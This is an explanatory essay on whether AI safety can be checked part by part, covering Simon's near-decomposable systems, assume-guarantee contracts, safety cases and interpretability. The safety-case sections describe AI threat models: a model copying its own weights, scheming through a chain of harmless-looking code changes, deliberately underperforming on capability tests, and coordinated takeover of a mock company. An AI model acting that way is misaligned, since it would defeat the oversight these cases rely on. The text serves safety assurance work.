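# The decomposability assumption in AI alignment, and what can replace it when it fails

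## What it means to check a system part by part

The decomposability assumption in AI alignment is the assumption that a system, or the question of its safety, divides into parts, and that checking each part separately is enough to check the whole. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Nobody can examine a large AI model all at once, so much of this work examines pieces. A team writing a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) breaks one big claim into smaller ones. A team running evaluations tests one ability or behaviour at a time. Interpretability researchers look inside the model for parts of the computation they can understand separately. In scalable oversight, where a weaker judge supervises work it could not assess unaided, researchers usually split a hard task into easier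 ones.

Engineers divide problems into parts so routinely that it is easy to overlook the assumption that the problem can be divided. Bridges and aircraft satisfy this assumption for reasons that may not apply to a trained neural network.

### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The economist Herbert Simon gave an early and still influential account of those reasons in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He described a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction has trouble working out what the whole will do. Faced with such a system, he wrote, "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

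His best-known illustration is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches contain 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he loses all his work on an unfinished watch whenever he takes a call. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Finished subassemblies hold together, so an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

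Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Tempus then completes a watch with probability 0.99^1000, which is fewer than 50 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he completes each with probability 0.99^10, or about nine times in ten. An interruption wastes about 5 parts' worth of his work, compared with about 100 for Tempus. Simon multiplied these ratios and concluded that Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. This overstates Hora's advantage because each subassembly he finishes takes ten steps, not five; an exact count gives a ratio of about 2,000. Simon did not want anyone to take the number seriously. He used the example to argue that complex things arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, which would explain why so many of the complex things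 around us have parts within parts.

That argument is about how things come to be built. Whether one can study the parts separately afterwards depends on how they interact, and to describe this Simon introduced the idea of near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between parts. He asked readers to imagine a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The table below gives invented figures for a small building of this kind, with two rooms, A and B, of two cubicles each, all in a row. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference between them.

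| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

The large numbers sit in two blocks, one per room, joined by a single weak link. If the four cubicles start at 30, 10, 20 and 0 degrees, room A settles almost at once at about 20 degrees and room B at about 10, each much as it would without the other. The two rooms then drift together towards 15, some two hundred times more slowly. During that drift, one thermometer per room is enough. Simon stated the general result that over a short period each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the rest, and that over a long period it depends on the rest only in an aggregate way. If the 1 in the table were 100, neither claim would hold. The division into rooms would no longer be meaningful, and an observer would need all four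 thermometers.

The better the approximation one wants, the weaker the links between parts must be. Simon granted that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems would meet a strict standard, but insisted that systems in nature and society often do. He also recognized that the world may look more decomposable than it is, because people may largely fail to observe or understand any important complex systems that lack weakly linked parts. He thought that real structure in the world was at least half of the explanation. His concern applies with some force to anyone who finds tidy parts inside an AI model, because those are also the easiest parts to find.

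### Three conditions

A checker needs more than weak interaction between the parts. The decomposability assumption combines three conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

Separability means that the parts have identifiable boundaries and interact weakly or in known ways. In Simon's example from economics, the price of most goods depends heavily on only a few other goods, so an economist can study industries more or less one by one. Household consumption fails this condition because it has strong links to most other sectors, and Simon had to loosen his definition to accommodate it. An inspector who examined each industry alone would miss the effects that pass between industries through household spending.

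Local checkability means that a checker of limited ability can judge each part on its own. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. If the dials are silent, the burglar should expect to try about fifty billion billion combinations. The silent safe's dials are just as separate, and each still has one correct setting, but the burglar can't tell whether any one dial is right until all ten are.

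Composability is the condition that the results for the parts combine into a conclusion about the whole. For example, two electric heaters might each draw 10 amps on a household circuit whose breaker trips above 15 amps. Each heater runs without trouble when tested alone, but running both trips the breaker. The heaters are separate objects, and the tests were easy and gave correct results, but each result held only while the other heater was off.

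### Contracts and traceability

Engineers deal with the heater problem by writing down the conditions under which a result holds, in a statement called a contract. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) sets out the usual form, a pair (A, G), where A describes the expected behaviour of a component's surroundings and G describes what the component must ensure whenever the surroundings satisfy A. For the heater, A might be that everything else on the circuit draws at most 5 amps, and G that the total stays at or below 15. The second heater draws 10 amps, so a designer can see on paper that it violates A.

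*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to the datasheets that come with components. A designer can analyse the whole system from the datasheets alone, and the analysis will hold for the finished system if every part matches its datasheet. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) explains that contracts also suit long supply chains, in which a manufacturer outsources subsystems and needs a guarantee that they will work together.

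The step from contracts for parts to a contract for the whole is known as assume-guarantee reasoning. Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "component C guarantees G under assumption A", a notation adapted from *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), and C₁ ∥ C₂ for two components running together. The simplest form of the rule is then:

If ⟨A⟩ C₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ C₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨A⟩ C₁ ∥ C₂ ⟨G⟩.

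Suppose a power supply delivers a steady 5 volts whenever the mains voltage is normal, and a thermometer reads correctly to within a degree whenever it receives a steady 5 volts. Then the thermometer, when powered by this supply, reads correctly to within a degree whenever the mains voltage is normal, and nobody has to test the pair to know it. This example meets all three conditions. The components have a boundary (the wire between them), someone can test each one alone, and the power supply guarantees exactly what the thermometer assumes (B, a steady 5 volts).

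The rule, however, depends on the assumptions being true. A contract is logically an implication, "if A then G", so a component whose surroundings violate A can do anything without breaking its contract. If two components each depend on the other's guarantee, the argument under this rule is circular. Engineers then need a stronger rule, which typically shows that neither component can be the first to fail.

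Formal contracts of this sort are a specialist's tool. A more common practice in safety engineering is requirement traceability, which means keeping explicit links from each requirement to the components that implement it and the tests that check it. NASA's *SWE-052* requires managers of the agency's more critical software projects to maintain such links in both directions between requirements, hazards, design components, code and tests. For example, a spacecraft's thrusters must not fire while it is docked, so an engineer writes a requirement that the software reject thruster commands when the docking latch is closed. The engineer assigns this check to a command-checking module, and a programmer writes the code. A tester then closes the latch in a simulator, sends a thruster command and confirms that the thrusters don't fire. Months later, a reviewer can follow the links from the hazard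 to the test, or from a line of code back to the reason it was written.

Following the links forward exposes missing work, such as a requirement with no code or no test. Following them backward exposes what NASA calls orphans, elements with no parent requirement, which the project team must justify or drop. Traceability helps less with composability, because a complete set of links shows that every requirement has a test but not that the requirements together make the spacecraft safe. NASA also notes that splitting a program into several items may create new requirements to check, covering how the items communicate, even though no requirement for the whole system mentions them.

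### What changes when the system is a trained network

A neural network computes its output using many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.1, the total is 0.7. This rule leaves positive totals unchanged, so 0.7 is the neuron's activation for this input. Activations vary from one input to the next, even though the weights stay the same. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The last layer produces the output, which for a language model is a score for every word or word fragment that could come next.

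A large language model has billions of weights, which are set by training rather than chosen by engineers. They usually begin as random numbers. The training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes together, and repeats this a very large number of times. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations that show helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. In its basic form, fine-tuning changes the existing weights and does not add a separate component for refusal.

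In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, a policy maps situations to actions. A monolithic learned policy is a policy made of a single trained network whose designers specified no internal parts. One example is an AI agent in which one network reads the contents of a screen and produces the next command. "Monolithic" refers only to the design, and training may well have produced parts that nobody specified. These parts may be hard to see because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties that it represents) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

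Designers choose the number and size of a network's layers. But Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that it is unclear whether the boundaries between layers and similar units correspond to anything meaningful, so techniques such as local verification and the repair of single components do not transfer naturally to networks. Anyone could see the walls in Simon's building, but in a network each neuron often feeds every neuron in the next layer, so blocks of strong interaction have to be found in the learned weights rather than in the wiring diagram.

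End-to-end training adjusts every weight between input and output to reduce the error at the final output. In a conventional lane-keeping car, one program finds the lane markings in the camera image, another plans a path, and a third turns the wheel. Each program has its own requirements, and the engineers have agreed on what passes between them, for example the position of the markings to within ten centimetres. If a single network is instead trained end to end to turn camera images into steering angles, there is no lane-finding program to test. Numbers still pass from layer to layer, but nobody has stated what the early layers must deliver to the later ones, so an inspector has no requirement to check them against. If the car drifts on wet roads, no one can trace the fault to a line of code and from there to a requirement.

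Aviation engineers have described this loss in most detail, because their standards depend heavily on traceability. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, calls for a trail from high-level requirements through low-level ones to source code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) observes that a trained network has no low-level design to trace through. The nearest thing to source code is the training process together with the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. Part of the problem arises before training. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, note that where an application needs a neural network, people typically cannot turn its requirements into low-level ones. Companies use networks to detect pedestrians, for example, largely because they cannot write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian.

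Structural coverage, a familiar measure of software testing, also stops being useful for neural networks. It is the share of the code that the tests run, and testers of ordinary software measure it because code that no test has run may hide a fault. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) states that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Full coverage is therefore no evidence that a network has been tested thoroughly.

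Sources disagree somewhat about what has gone wrong. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* puts much of the blame on a lack of determinism, arguing that engineers cannot confirm a behaviour by repeating a test if the output may vary by design. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of trained models as statistical but neither random nor unpredictable, since similar inputs get consistent responses. Their account seems closer to the main problem. Someone who freezes a network's weights and turns off any random choice among outputs can repeat a test as often as they like. But they still cannot treat a passed test as evidence that an identifiable part of the system works, because no requirement can be traced to such a part.

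The remaining option is to test the network from outside. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) accepts that nobody can fully characterise how the weights lead to a given output, or test every possible input, so it relies on statistics. Engineers measure performance on a sample chosen to span the conditions in which the system will operate. The European and American regulators have moved in a similar direction. In the guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, the unit of assurance is the "machine learning constituent", meaning a model or group of models together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. Engineers still divide the aircraft into components, but they do not divide the network itself.

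Regulators do not yet fully trust this arrangement. The European agency has said it will initially exclude machine learning from the two most critical grades of component. The American agency worked through an early case with Collins Aerospace, involving a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot. It chose this case partly because so little depends on the network.

### Four ways of dividing the problem

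A network that suggests altitudes has one narrow job, and engineers can describe the conditions in which it will do that job. General-purpose AI models have neither advantage, so alignment researchers have tried dividing the safety claim, the behaviour, the computation or the task instead. A model might be divisible in one of these ways but not in another. Treating all four methods as cases of one shared assumption is an interpretation, since researchers usually state the premise only for their own method and in that method's vocabulary. In the table, a circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation.

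| Method | What it divides | What people check | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whether the evidence supports each smaller claim | An argument leads from the smaller claims to the main one |
| Evaluations | The system's behaviour | Performance on separate tests of abilities and tendencies | Developers compare the set of results with limits for release or use |
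| Interpretability | The network's computation | What individual features and circuits do, and what happens when researchers alter them | Researchers assemble an account of how the parts produce the output |
| Scalable oversight | The task, or the argument for an answer | Whether each smaller answer or step is correct | A judge builds the final answer from checked pieces, or decides the whole on a disputed step |

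## The case for dividing the safety claim: safety cases and evaluations

When a single end-to-end network steers a car, engineers have no lane-finding program to test, but they can still divide the claim that the car is safe. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) divide it by the stages of the engineers' work. They split three phases (writing requirements, testing the car against them, and monitoring it on the road) into fifteen stages, such as planning the tests or handling incidents. They then split the claim about each stage into six, covering its people, tools, methods, materials, surroundings and measurements. This gives ninety smaller claims, none of which is about a part of the network.

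Safety cases for AI rest on the same idea, that people can divide an argument about a model even if they can't divide the model. But Chen and colleagues need a further claim that the requirements are complete and correct. Engineers often choose a neural network because they can't write complete requirements for the task, so this claim is also hard to establish.

### Six steps from a deployment to its subsystems

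Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed an early framework for dividing the claim that an advanced AI deployment won't cause a catastrophe. It has six steps:

1. Developers define the whole deployment, including every AI model, the supporting software, the people who review flagged outputs, and the setting. They might propose, for example, to give 1,000 test users access through a chat window.
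2. They replace "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, such as a model copying its own weights off the company's servers.
3. They justify the assumptions that don't depend on how the AI behaves, for instance that outside hackers can't steal the weights unaided.
4. They divide the deployment into subsystems small enough to analyse. One subsystem might be an AI agent together with a second model that monitors its outputs.
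5. They estimate the chance that any subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. They estimate the chance that subsystems cause one together.

For the fifth step, Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, which they compare to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the AI couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting (the robber is an infant). In a control argument, it couldn't get past the safeguards (the robber is in jail). In a trustworthiness argument, it wouldn't cause the harm even if it could (the robber doesn't steal). Researchers have since sketched a version of this argument that relies on debate between AI systems. In a deference argument, a credible AI adviser vouches for the system (the head of a security firm says the diamond is safe).

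Clymer and colleagues reject estimating the total risk as if each subsystem had an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, partly because developers would notice some failed attempts and respond. Under that model, if each of *n* subsystems had a chance *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 63% for a million subsystems with a one-in-a-million chance each. Suppose instead that developers withdraw all their systems the first time they catch an attempt. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developers catch one. If attempts are independent and continue until one or the other happens, the probability is *s*/(*s* + *c*), where *s* is the chance that a given attempt succeeds and *c* is the chance that developers catch it. If 1% of attempts succeed, developers catch 24% and the rest fail unnoticed, the risk is 4%. This is still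 too simple, because an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn about the safeguards and do better next time. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

The formula also requires attempts to come one at a time. Many AI systems might instead act at once, before developers can respond, or a malicious prompt might spread from one system to the next. Clymer and colleagues address such cases in their sixth step, but they call it generally impractical to apply their earlier arguments to a large collection of AI systems. To test a thousand systems in the same way as one, for example, developers would have to fine-tune all thousand to coordinate in seizing control of a mock AI company. They suggest less direct methods instead, such as monitoring messages between systems or measuring how much better the systems' joint work becomes as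 their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Clymer and colleagues therefore don't assume that subsystems are separable, but they leave the interactions to the last step, where their methods are weakest.

### Goal structuring notation and Assurance 2.0

Developers who follow these steps soon have dozens of claims and need a way to show which ones support which. Clymer and colleagues recommend goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart that is a standard format for safety cases in the UK. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim to justify. A parallelogram below it holds a strategy, such as "argue over each unacceptable outcome in turn", and the strategy leads to smaller goals. Each line of goals ends in a solution, which is an item of evidence. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. One kind of arrow links a goal to its support, and another links it to background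 information.

A tidy chart can still contain a bad argument. Chen and colleagues point out that the notation offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the chart to document decisions they have already made.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, tried to make the reasoning stricter. They allow five kinds of step. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, substitution replaces a claim with a related one that is easier to assess, calculation derives a number, evidence incorporation ties a claim to a test or some other observation, and decomposition divides a claim into smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger claim, not merely suggest it. A writer who divides a claim by hazard or component must therefore show that the list of hazards or components is complete, and that what holds for each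 item also holds for the whole. "Draws less than 15 amps" fails the second condition, because two heaters can each draw less than 15 amps but together draw more. The writer states these conditions in a side-claim, which needs its own evidence.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims cover the monitoring, the revision of the safety case and the emergency shutdown. Even if each activity is as quick as the developer promises, the main claim follows only with the side-claim that the activities happen in sequence and without delay. Otherwise, a weekend might pass between one activity and the next.

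Once someone has written down a side-claim, reviewers can challenge it. In Assurance 2.0, a specific doubt about a safety case is called a defeater, and Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, an undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, however good, doesn't support the claim. In their example, the developer has successfully tested its shutdown procedure, but there is evidence that staff won't follow it under pressure. The developer has to answer this doubt, change the system or the argument, or record the doubt as a risk it accepts.

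### One branch from top to bottom

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out a full branch of an inability argument. The branch begins with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk and ends with the model's scores in hacking exercises. A risk model connects the two by describing a specific way for harm to happen, with an attacker, a method and a target. The attacker in this branch has no technical expertise and uses the AI to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.

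Nobody can safely run that experiment, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that should reveal whether the model has the dangerous ability. Here the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the string or doesn't. The table below follows the branch downwards and lists the assumptions behind each step.

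| To support the claim that | developers argue that | and assume that | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model poses no unacceptable risk | it poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and likewise for other areas such as biology | the list covers every major area, and acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one | Composability |
| it poses no unacceptable cyber risk | it adds no serious danger from conventional attacks or from novel ones | every attack is conventional or novel | None (true by definition) |
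| it adds no serious danger from conventional attacks | it can't raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and likewise for other risk models | the list of risk models includes the easiest ones | Composability |
| it can't raise a non-expert to that level | it scores below one threshold at finding vulnerabilities and below another at exploiting them | the tasks reflect real attacks, and the abilities are no more dangerous together than the separate scores suggest | Separability |
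| it scores below both thresholds | the test results are correct | the evaluators drew out everything the model can do | Local checkability |

Goemans and colleagues recommend expert review for some of these assumptions and offer no evidence for others, such as the assumption that they have identified every important way an evaluation can underestimate what a model can do. They also suggest a shortcut for the risk models, because a model too weak for the easiest attacks is, they reason, unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves a lot of testing, but it works only if the attacks that are easiest for people are also the easiest for the model. And because governments keep some methods of attack secret, developers may not know which attacks to include.

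### How evaluations supply the evidence

The hacking exercises cover one area of risk, and developers repeat the process for others. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case modelled on developers' own safety frameworks. The main claim is that a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Developers divide this claim into capability red lines, levels of dangerous ability that the system must not reach, and present evidence that it hasn't crossed any of them.

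Clymer and colleagues give examples of tests that might support such lines. For biology, the threat is a terrorist who asks a chatbot for instructions to make a weapon, and the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of related questions correctly. For autonomy, the threat is an AI that survives and copies itself on the internet and accumulates money, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For cybersecurity, the threat is an AI that breaks into a laboratory's servers, and the proxy task is to spot weaknesses in a login system. These tasks are now far too easy to separate safe models from dangerous ones, but developers still use the same reasoning: if a model fails the proxy task, they infer that it doesn't pose the threat.

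Each threshold can trigger its own precautions. Clymer and colleagues cite an early policy of the AI company Anthropic, which promised specific measures to protect a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. In their reconstruction, the policy's argument is that AI systems are probably safe if they can't replicate on their own, or if their weights are secure and the developer monitors what they do on its servers. Separate thresholds let biologists work on one while security experts work on another. But such thresholds also encourage developers to treat abilities and behaviours as independent, although training aimed at one behaviour sometimes changes others.

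The test conditions also have to represent the conditions of use. Evaluators may let the model work alone, give it hints, or measure how much it helps human participants. Goemans and colleagues consider studies with participants informative but difficult, partly because a volunteer may be less determined than a real attacker. Users may also give the model better tools than the evaluators did. To reduce the gap between test and use, evaluators can fine-tune the model on examples of people completing the task. If it still fails, they have better reason to think it lacks the ability. Developers can also leave a margin of safety by testing easier versions of a dangerous task and stopping well before the model can do the dangerous task itself.

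Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to think about how much a failed test is worth. They argue that good evidence must be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and one measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is its probability if c is false. Values near 1 mean strong support and values near 0 mean almost none. Let c be the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and e its failure on a proxy task. Suppose a model without the ability fails 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, the measure is 0.9. But if poor prompting, or deliberate underperformance by the model, would make a capable model fail 75% of the time, the measure falls to about 0.12. The test and its result are identical in both cases. Bloomfield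 and Rushby usually advise against assigning real numbers here, because the main benefit is that evaluators have to ask how a dangerous model would have scored.

Inability arguments also weaken when models become capable enough to pass the tests for dangerous abilities. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues rated capability evaluations as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expected them to scale poorly. They reasoned that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect that inability arguments will no longer be viable for the most capable systems. Developers will then have to show that safeguards would contain a dangerous model, or that the model wouldn't misuse its abilities.

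### A safety case for a coding agent

Barrett and colleagues worked through a safety case that relies mainly on safeguards. In their example, a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The top claim is that over three months the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, which they define as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

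The team divides this allowance by cause. Harms that involve human malice get 1 in 20,000, and harms without it get the other 1 in 20,000. The team splits the second allowance into 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, where the AI covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's. Adding the allowances up makes sense only if every possible harm belongs to exactly one branch, so the team states this in a side-claim and assigns any harm with several causes to the dominant one. They also record as a defeater that nobody has tested this rule on mixed cases. When they compared their work with guidance on human insiders, they found mixed cases they had missed, such as an AI that manipulates an employee or helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

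Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through the company's own computer systems. The team hasn't yet decided how to divide the allowance between these two routes. In their draft, the robots' code alone takes up the full 1 in 40,000.

For the code, they plan physical limits on the robots and checks on every change the agent makes. Each change must match an approved requirement, several automated tools must examine it, and two people must review it if it affects safety. RobotCorp would also analyse the agent's changes together rather than assume that a series of safe changes is safe, because the agent could spread an attack over several changes that each look harmless. The team needs a side-claim that no two kinds of check fail for the same reason, but they note that tools chosen for their variety might still miss the same faults.

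The unfinished parts are easy to find. The team marks the evidence for its code checks as still to be gathered and lists 18 defeaters, one of which is that the 1-in-10,000 target isn't derived from anything. The team then changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the safeguards. A role-playing exercise can't show that a real company under commercial pressure would do the same, but it does show that dividing a safety argument can expose a weak plan before anyone acts on it.

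### What a divided argument offers

Defenders of this approach can point out that developers already rely on a divided argument, even if they don't write it down. A company that releases a model because it stayed below several thresholds is assuming that the thresholds cover the dangers and that the tests measured what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues present their template as a way to make this implicit argument explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want strict reasoning steps so that doubts have "nowhere to hide". They suggest that a writer who can't yet complete a step add a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here", which remains as a reminder because nobody can support it with evidence.

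There is some evidence that this helps reviewers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise Goemans and colleagues for supporting their claim about novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument to connect the two. Barrett and colleagues had already expanded that claim in 2025, which is where the seven-day example comes from. Both groups could find the weak point quickly because the template labelled it and placed it in the diagram.

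Reviewers are less likely to notice a threat that nobody wrote down. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge an old criticism that safety cases often leave out important threats and that evaluators may miss the omission. Barrett and colleagues add a newer concern, that AI can now produce safety documents that seem coherent even when nobody involved understands the system.

Dividing the safety claim should also let a developer assemble evidence about a model once and pass it on to every customer. The RobotCorp team tried, without success, to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had argued that scheming couldn't lead to severe harm in deployments inside Google, but it relied on Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp would not have. The reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit, and the case also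 had unresolved defeaters. In contract terms, RobotCorp could not satisfy the assumptions, and the guarantee was too weak for its purpose. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases with explicit conditions of use, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes automating much of this. In the Composable Assurance Framework, developers attach a machine-readable safety assertion to each component, such as a robustness score or a finding that a model contains no deceptive circuits. Formal rules determine which assertions carry over when developers combine components, and software blocks any deployment that violates a preset policy. Zhao demonstrated the method on a system that pairs a language model with document retrieval. Software can apply such rules consistently, but someone still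 has to show that the rules are right. For example, a robustness score from testing a model alone may not predict well how the model behaves when it reads a retrieved document that an attacker planted.

### York's whole-system criticism

Safety engineers at the University of York support safety cases but object to how AI researchers have adapted them. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that most work on frontier AI examines a model's capabilities apart from any particular deployment. In their view, a model can't produce harm on its own. A model that explains how to make a pathogen becomes dangerous when someone has the intent and resources to act on the explanation, so a threshold for "dangerous capability" mixes facts about the model with facts about society.

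The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument starts from the whole system. At the top is an ethical argument that weighs safety against values such as fairness and human autonomy. Below it is an argument about the system and its setting, and below that are arguments about the AI models inside the system. One example is a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires. The engineers began with the hazards that firefighters might miss a real fire or go to one that doesn't exist. From these they derived requirements for the alert service. For example, it had to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. They needed the hazards to decide how accurate the network had to be.

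A defender can reply that this argument is modular too. Habli and colleagues draw it in goal structuring notation, with separate modules for ethics, systems and models, and expect a large project to need several system modules. They accept division but want it to begin with the system and its hazards, and want the modules to stay linked so that a finding in one can change another. Clymer and colleagues also begin by defining the deployment and its unacceptable outcomes, although they consider only catastrophes. A defender can add that the maker of a general-purpose model can't write a safety case for every hospital and factory that might use it. That is fair, but RobotCorp's experience supports York's argument, because RobotCorp couldn't rely on evidence about the model without knowing which surroundings the evidence assumed.

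Feakins and colleagues make a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that frontier safety cases start too late because developers build a model first and then look for evidence that it is safe to release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the safety argument. A defender could add branches for earlier stages, and other researchers have suggested a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this would break up a process whose steps depend on one another. Dependence alone doesn't rule out separate cases. A thermometer depends on its power supply, but its designer can state exactly what the power supply must deliver. Developers can't yet state exactly what pretraining must deliver to later stages.

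## The case that a trained network has parts that can be found

Developers can't specify what pretraining must produce, partly because nobody can describe in detail what it has produced. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by reverse-engineering trained networks, as a programmer might do with software that comes without source code. The most ambitious want to explain a whole network through its parts, well enough to predict its behavior on untested inputs. The designers of a monolithic network don't specify such parts, so this plan works only if training has produced some.

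### The argument from size

A prompt of just 20 word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^94 forms, so evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of them. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the number of possible inputs as the central obstacle to understanding networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), he argues that considering only realistic inputs doesn't solve the problem, because even these vary in too many ways. For example, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

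Programmers can understand ordinary software despite the same problem, because code is far shorter than a table of everything the program could do. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but Olah points out that people have often understood very large compiled programs.

Olah compares studying a neural network to reverse engineering a computer program, with the weights as the instructions and the activations as the memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to a programmer who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has no variable names and must work out how the memory divides into variables and what each one holds. Researchers likewise have to divide the activations into pieces that they can understand independently.

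Suppose a layer's activations encode 100 features, each either present or absent, which gives about 10^30 combinations. If each feature means the same thing regardless of which others are present, a researcher has only 100 meanings to learn. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this decomposability and consider it the most important property a network's representations could have. It is a demanding form of separability because it concerns what the parts mean as well as how strongly they interact. Olah thinks it matters more than large-scale modularity, just as a program whose memory had no coherent variables would be much harder to follow than even a program written as one giant function.

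### The hope of listing every feature

Safety researchers want to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive its users. This claim covers every possible input, so passing tests can't establish it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a complete list of a network's features would be a large step towards such claims. Researchers could then make statements about all the features at once and perhaps show that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. They might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

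Suppose a loan-screening network has 50 features. If researchers know all 50 and every connection between them, and no connections lead from the feature for an applicant's religion to the decision, then that feature can't affect the decision on any application. This holds even for untested applications because it follows from the network's parts and how they are connected. But inspecting the features one by one isn't enough to rule out religion's influence. An applicant's surname and neighbourhood might together reveal their religion, so the researchers would also have to check what the network computes from combinations of harmless-looking features.

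A large language model probably has many millions of features, too many for people to inspect individually. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) proposes that features come in families, so someone who understands a family's pattern doesn't need to study every member. For example, a vision network may have a set of curve detectors that differ only in orientation, and a language model may have neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. Olah also hopes that many features recur across networks, so that work on one model would carry over to the next. Other AI systems could do some of the inspection, but then people would have to trust those systems.

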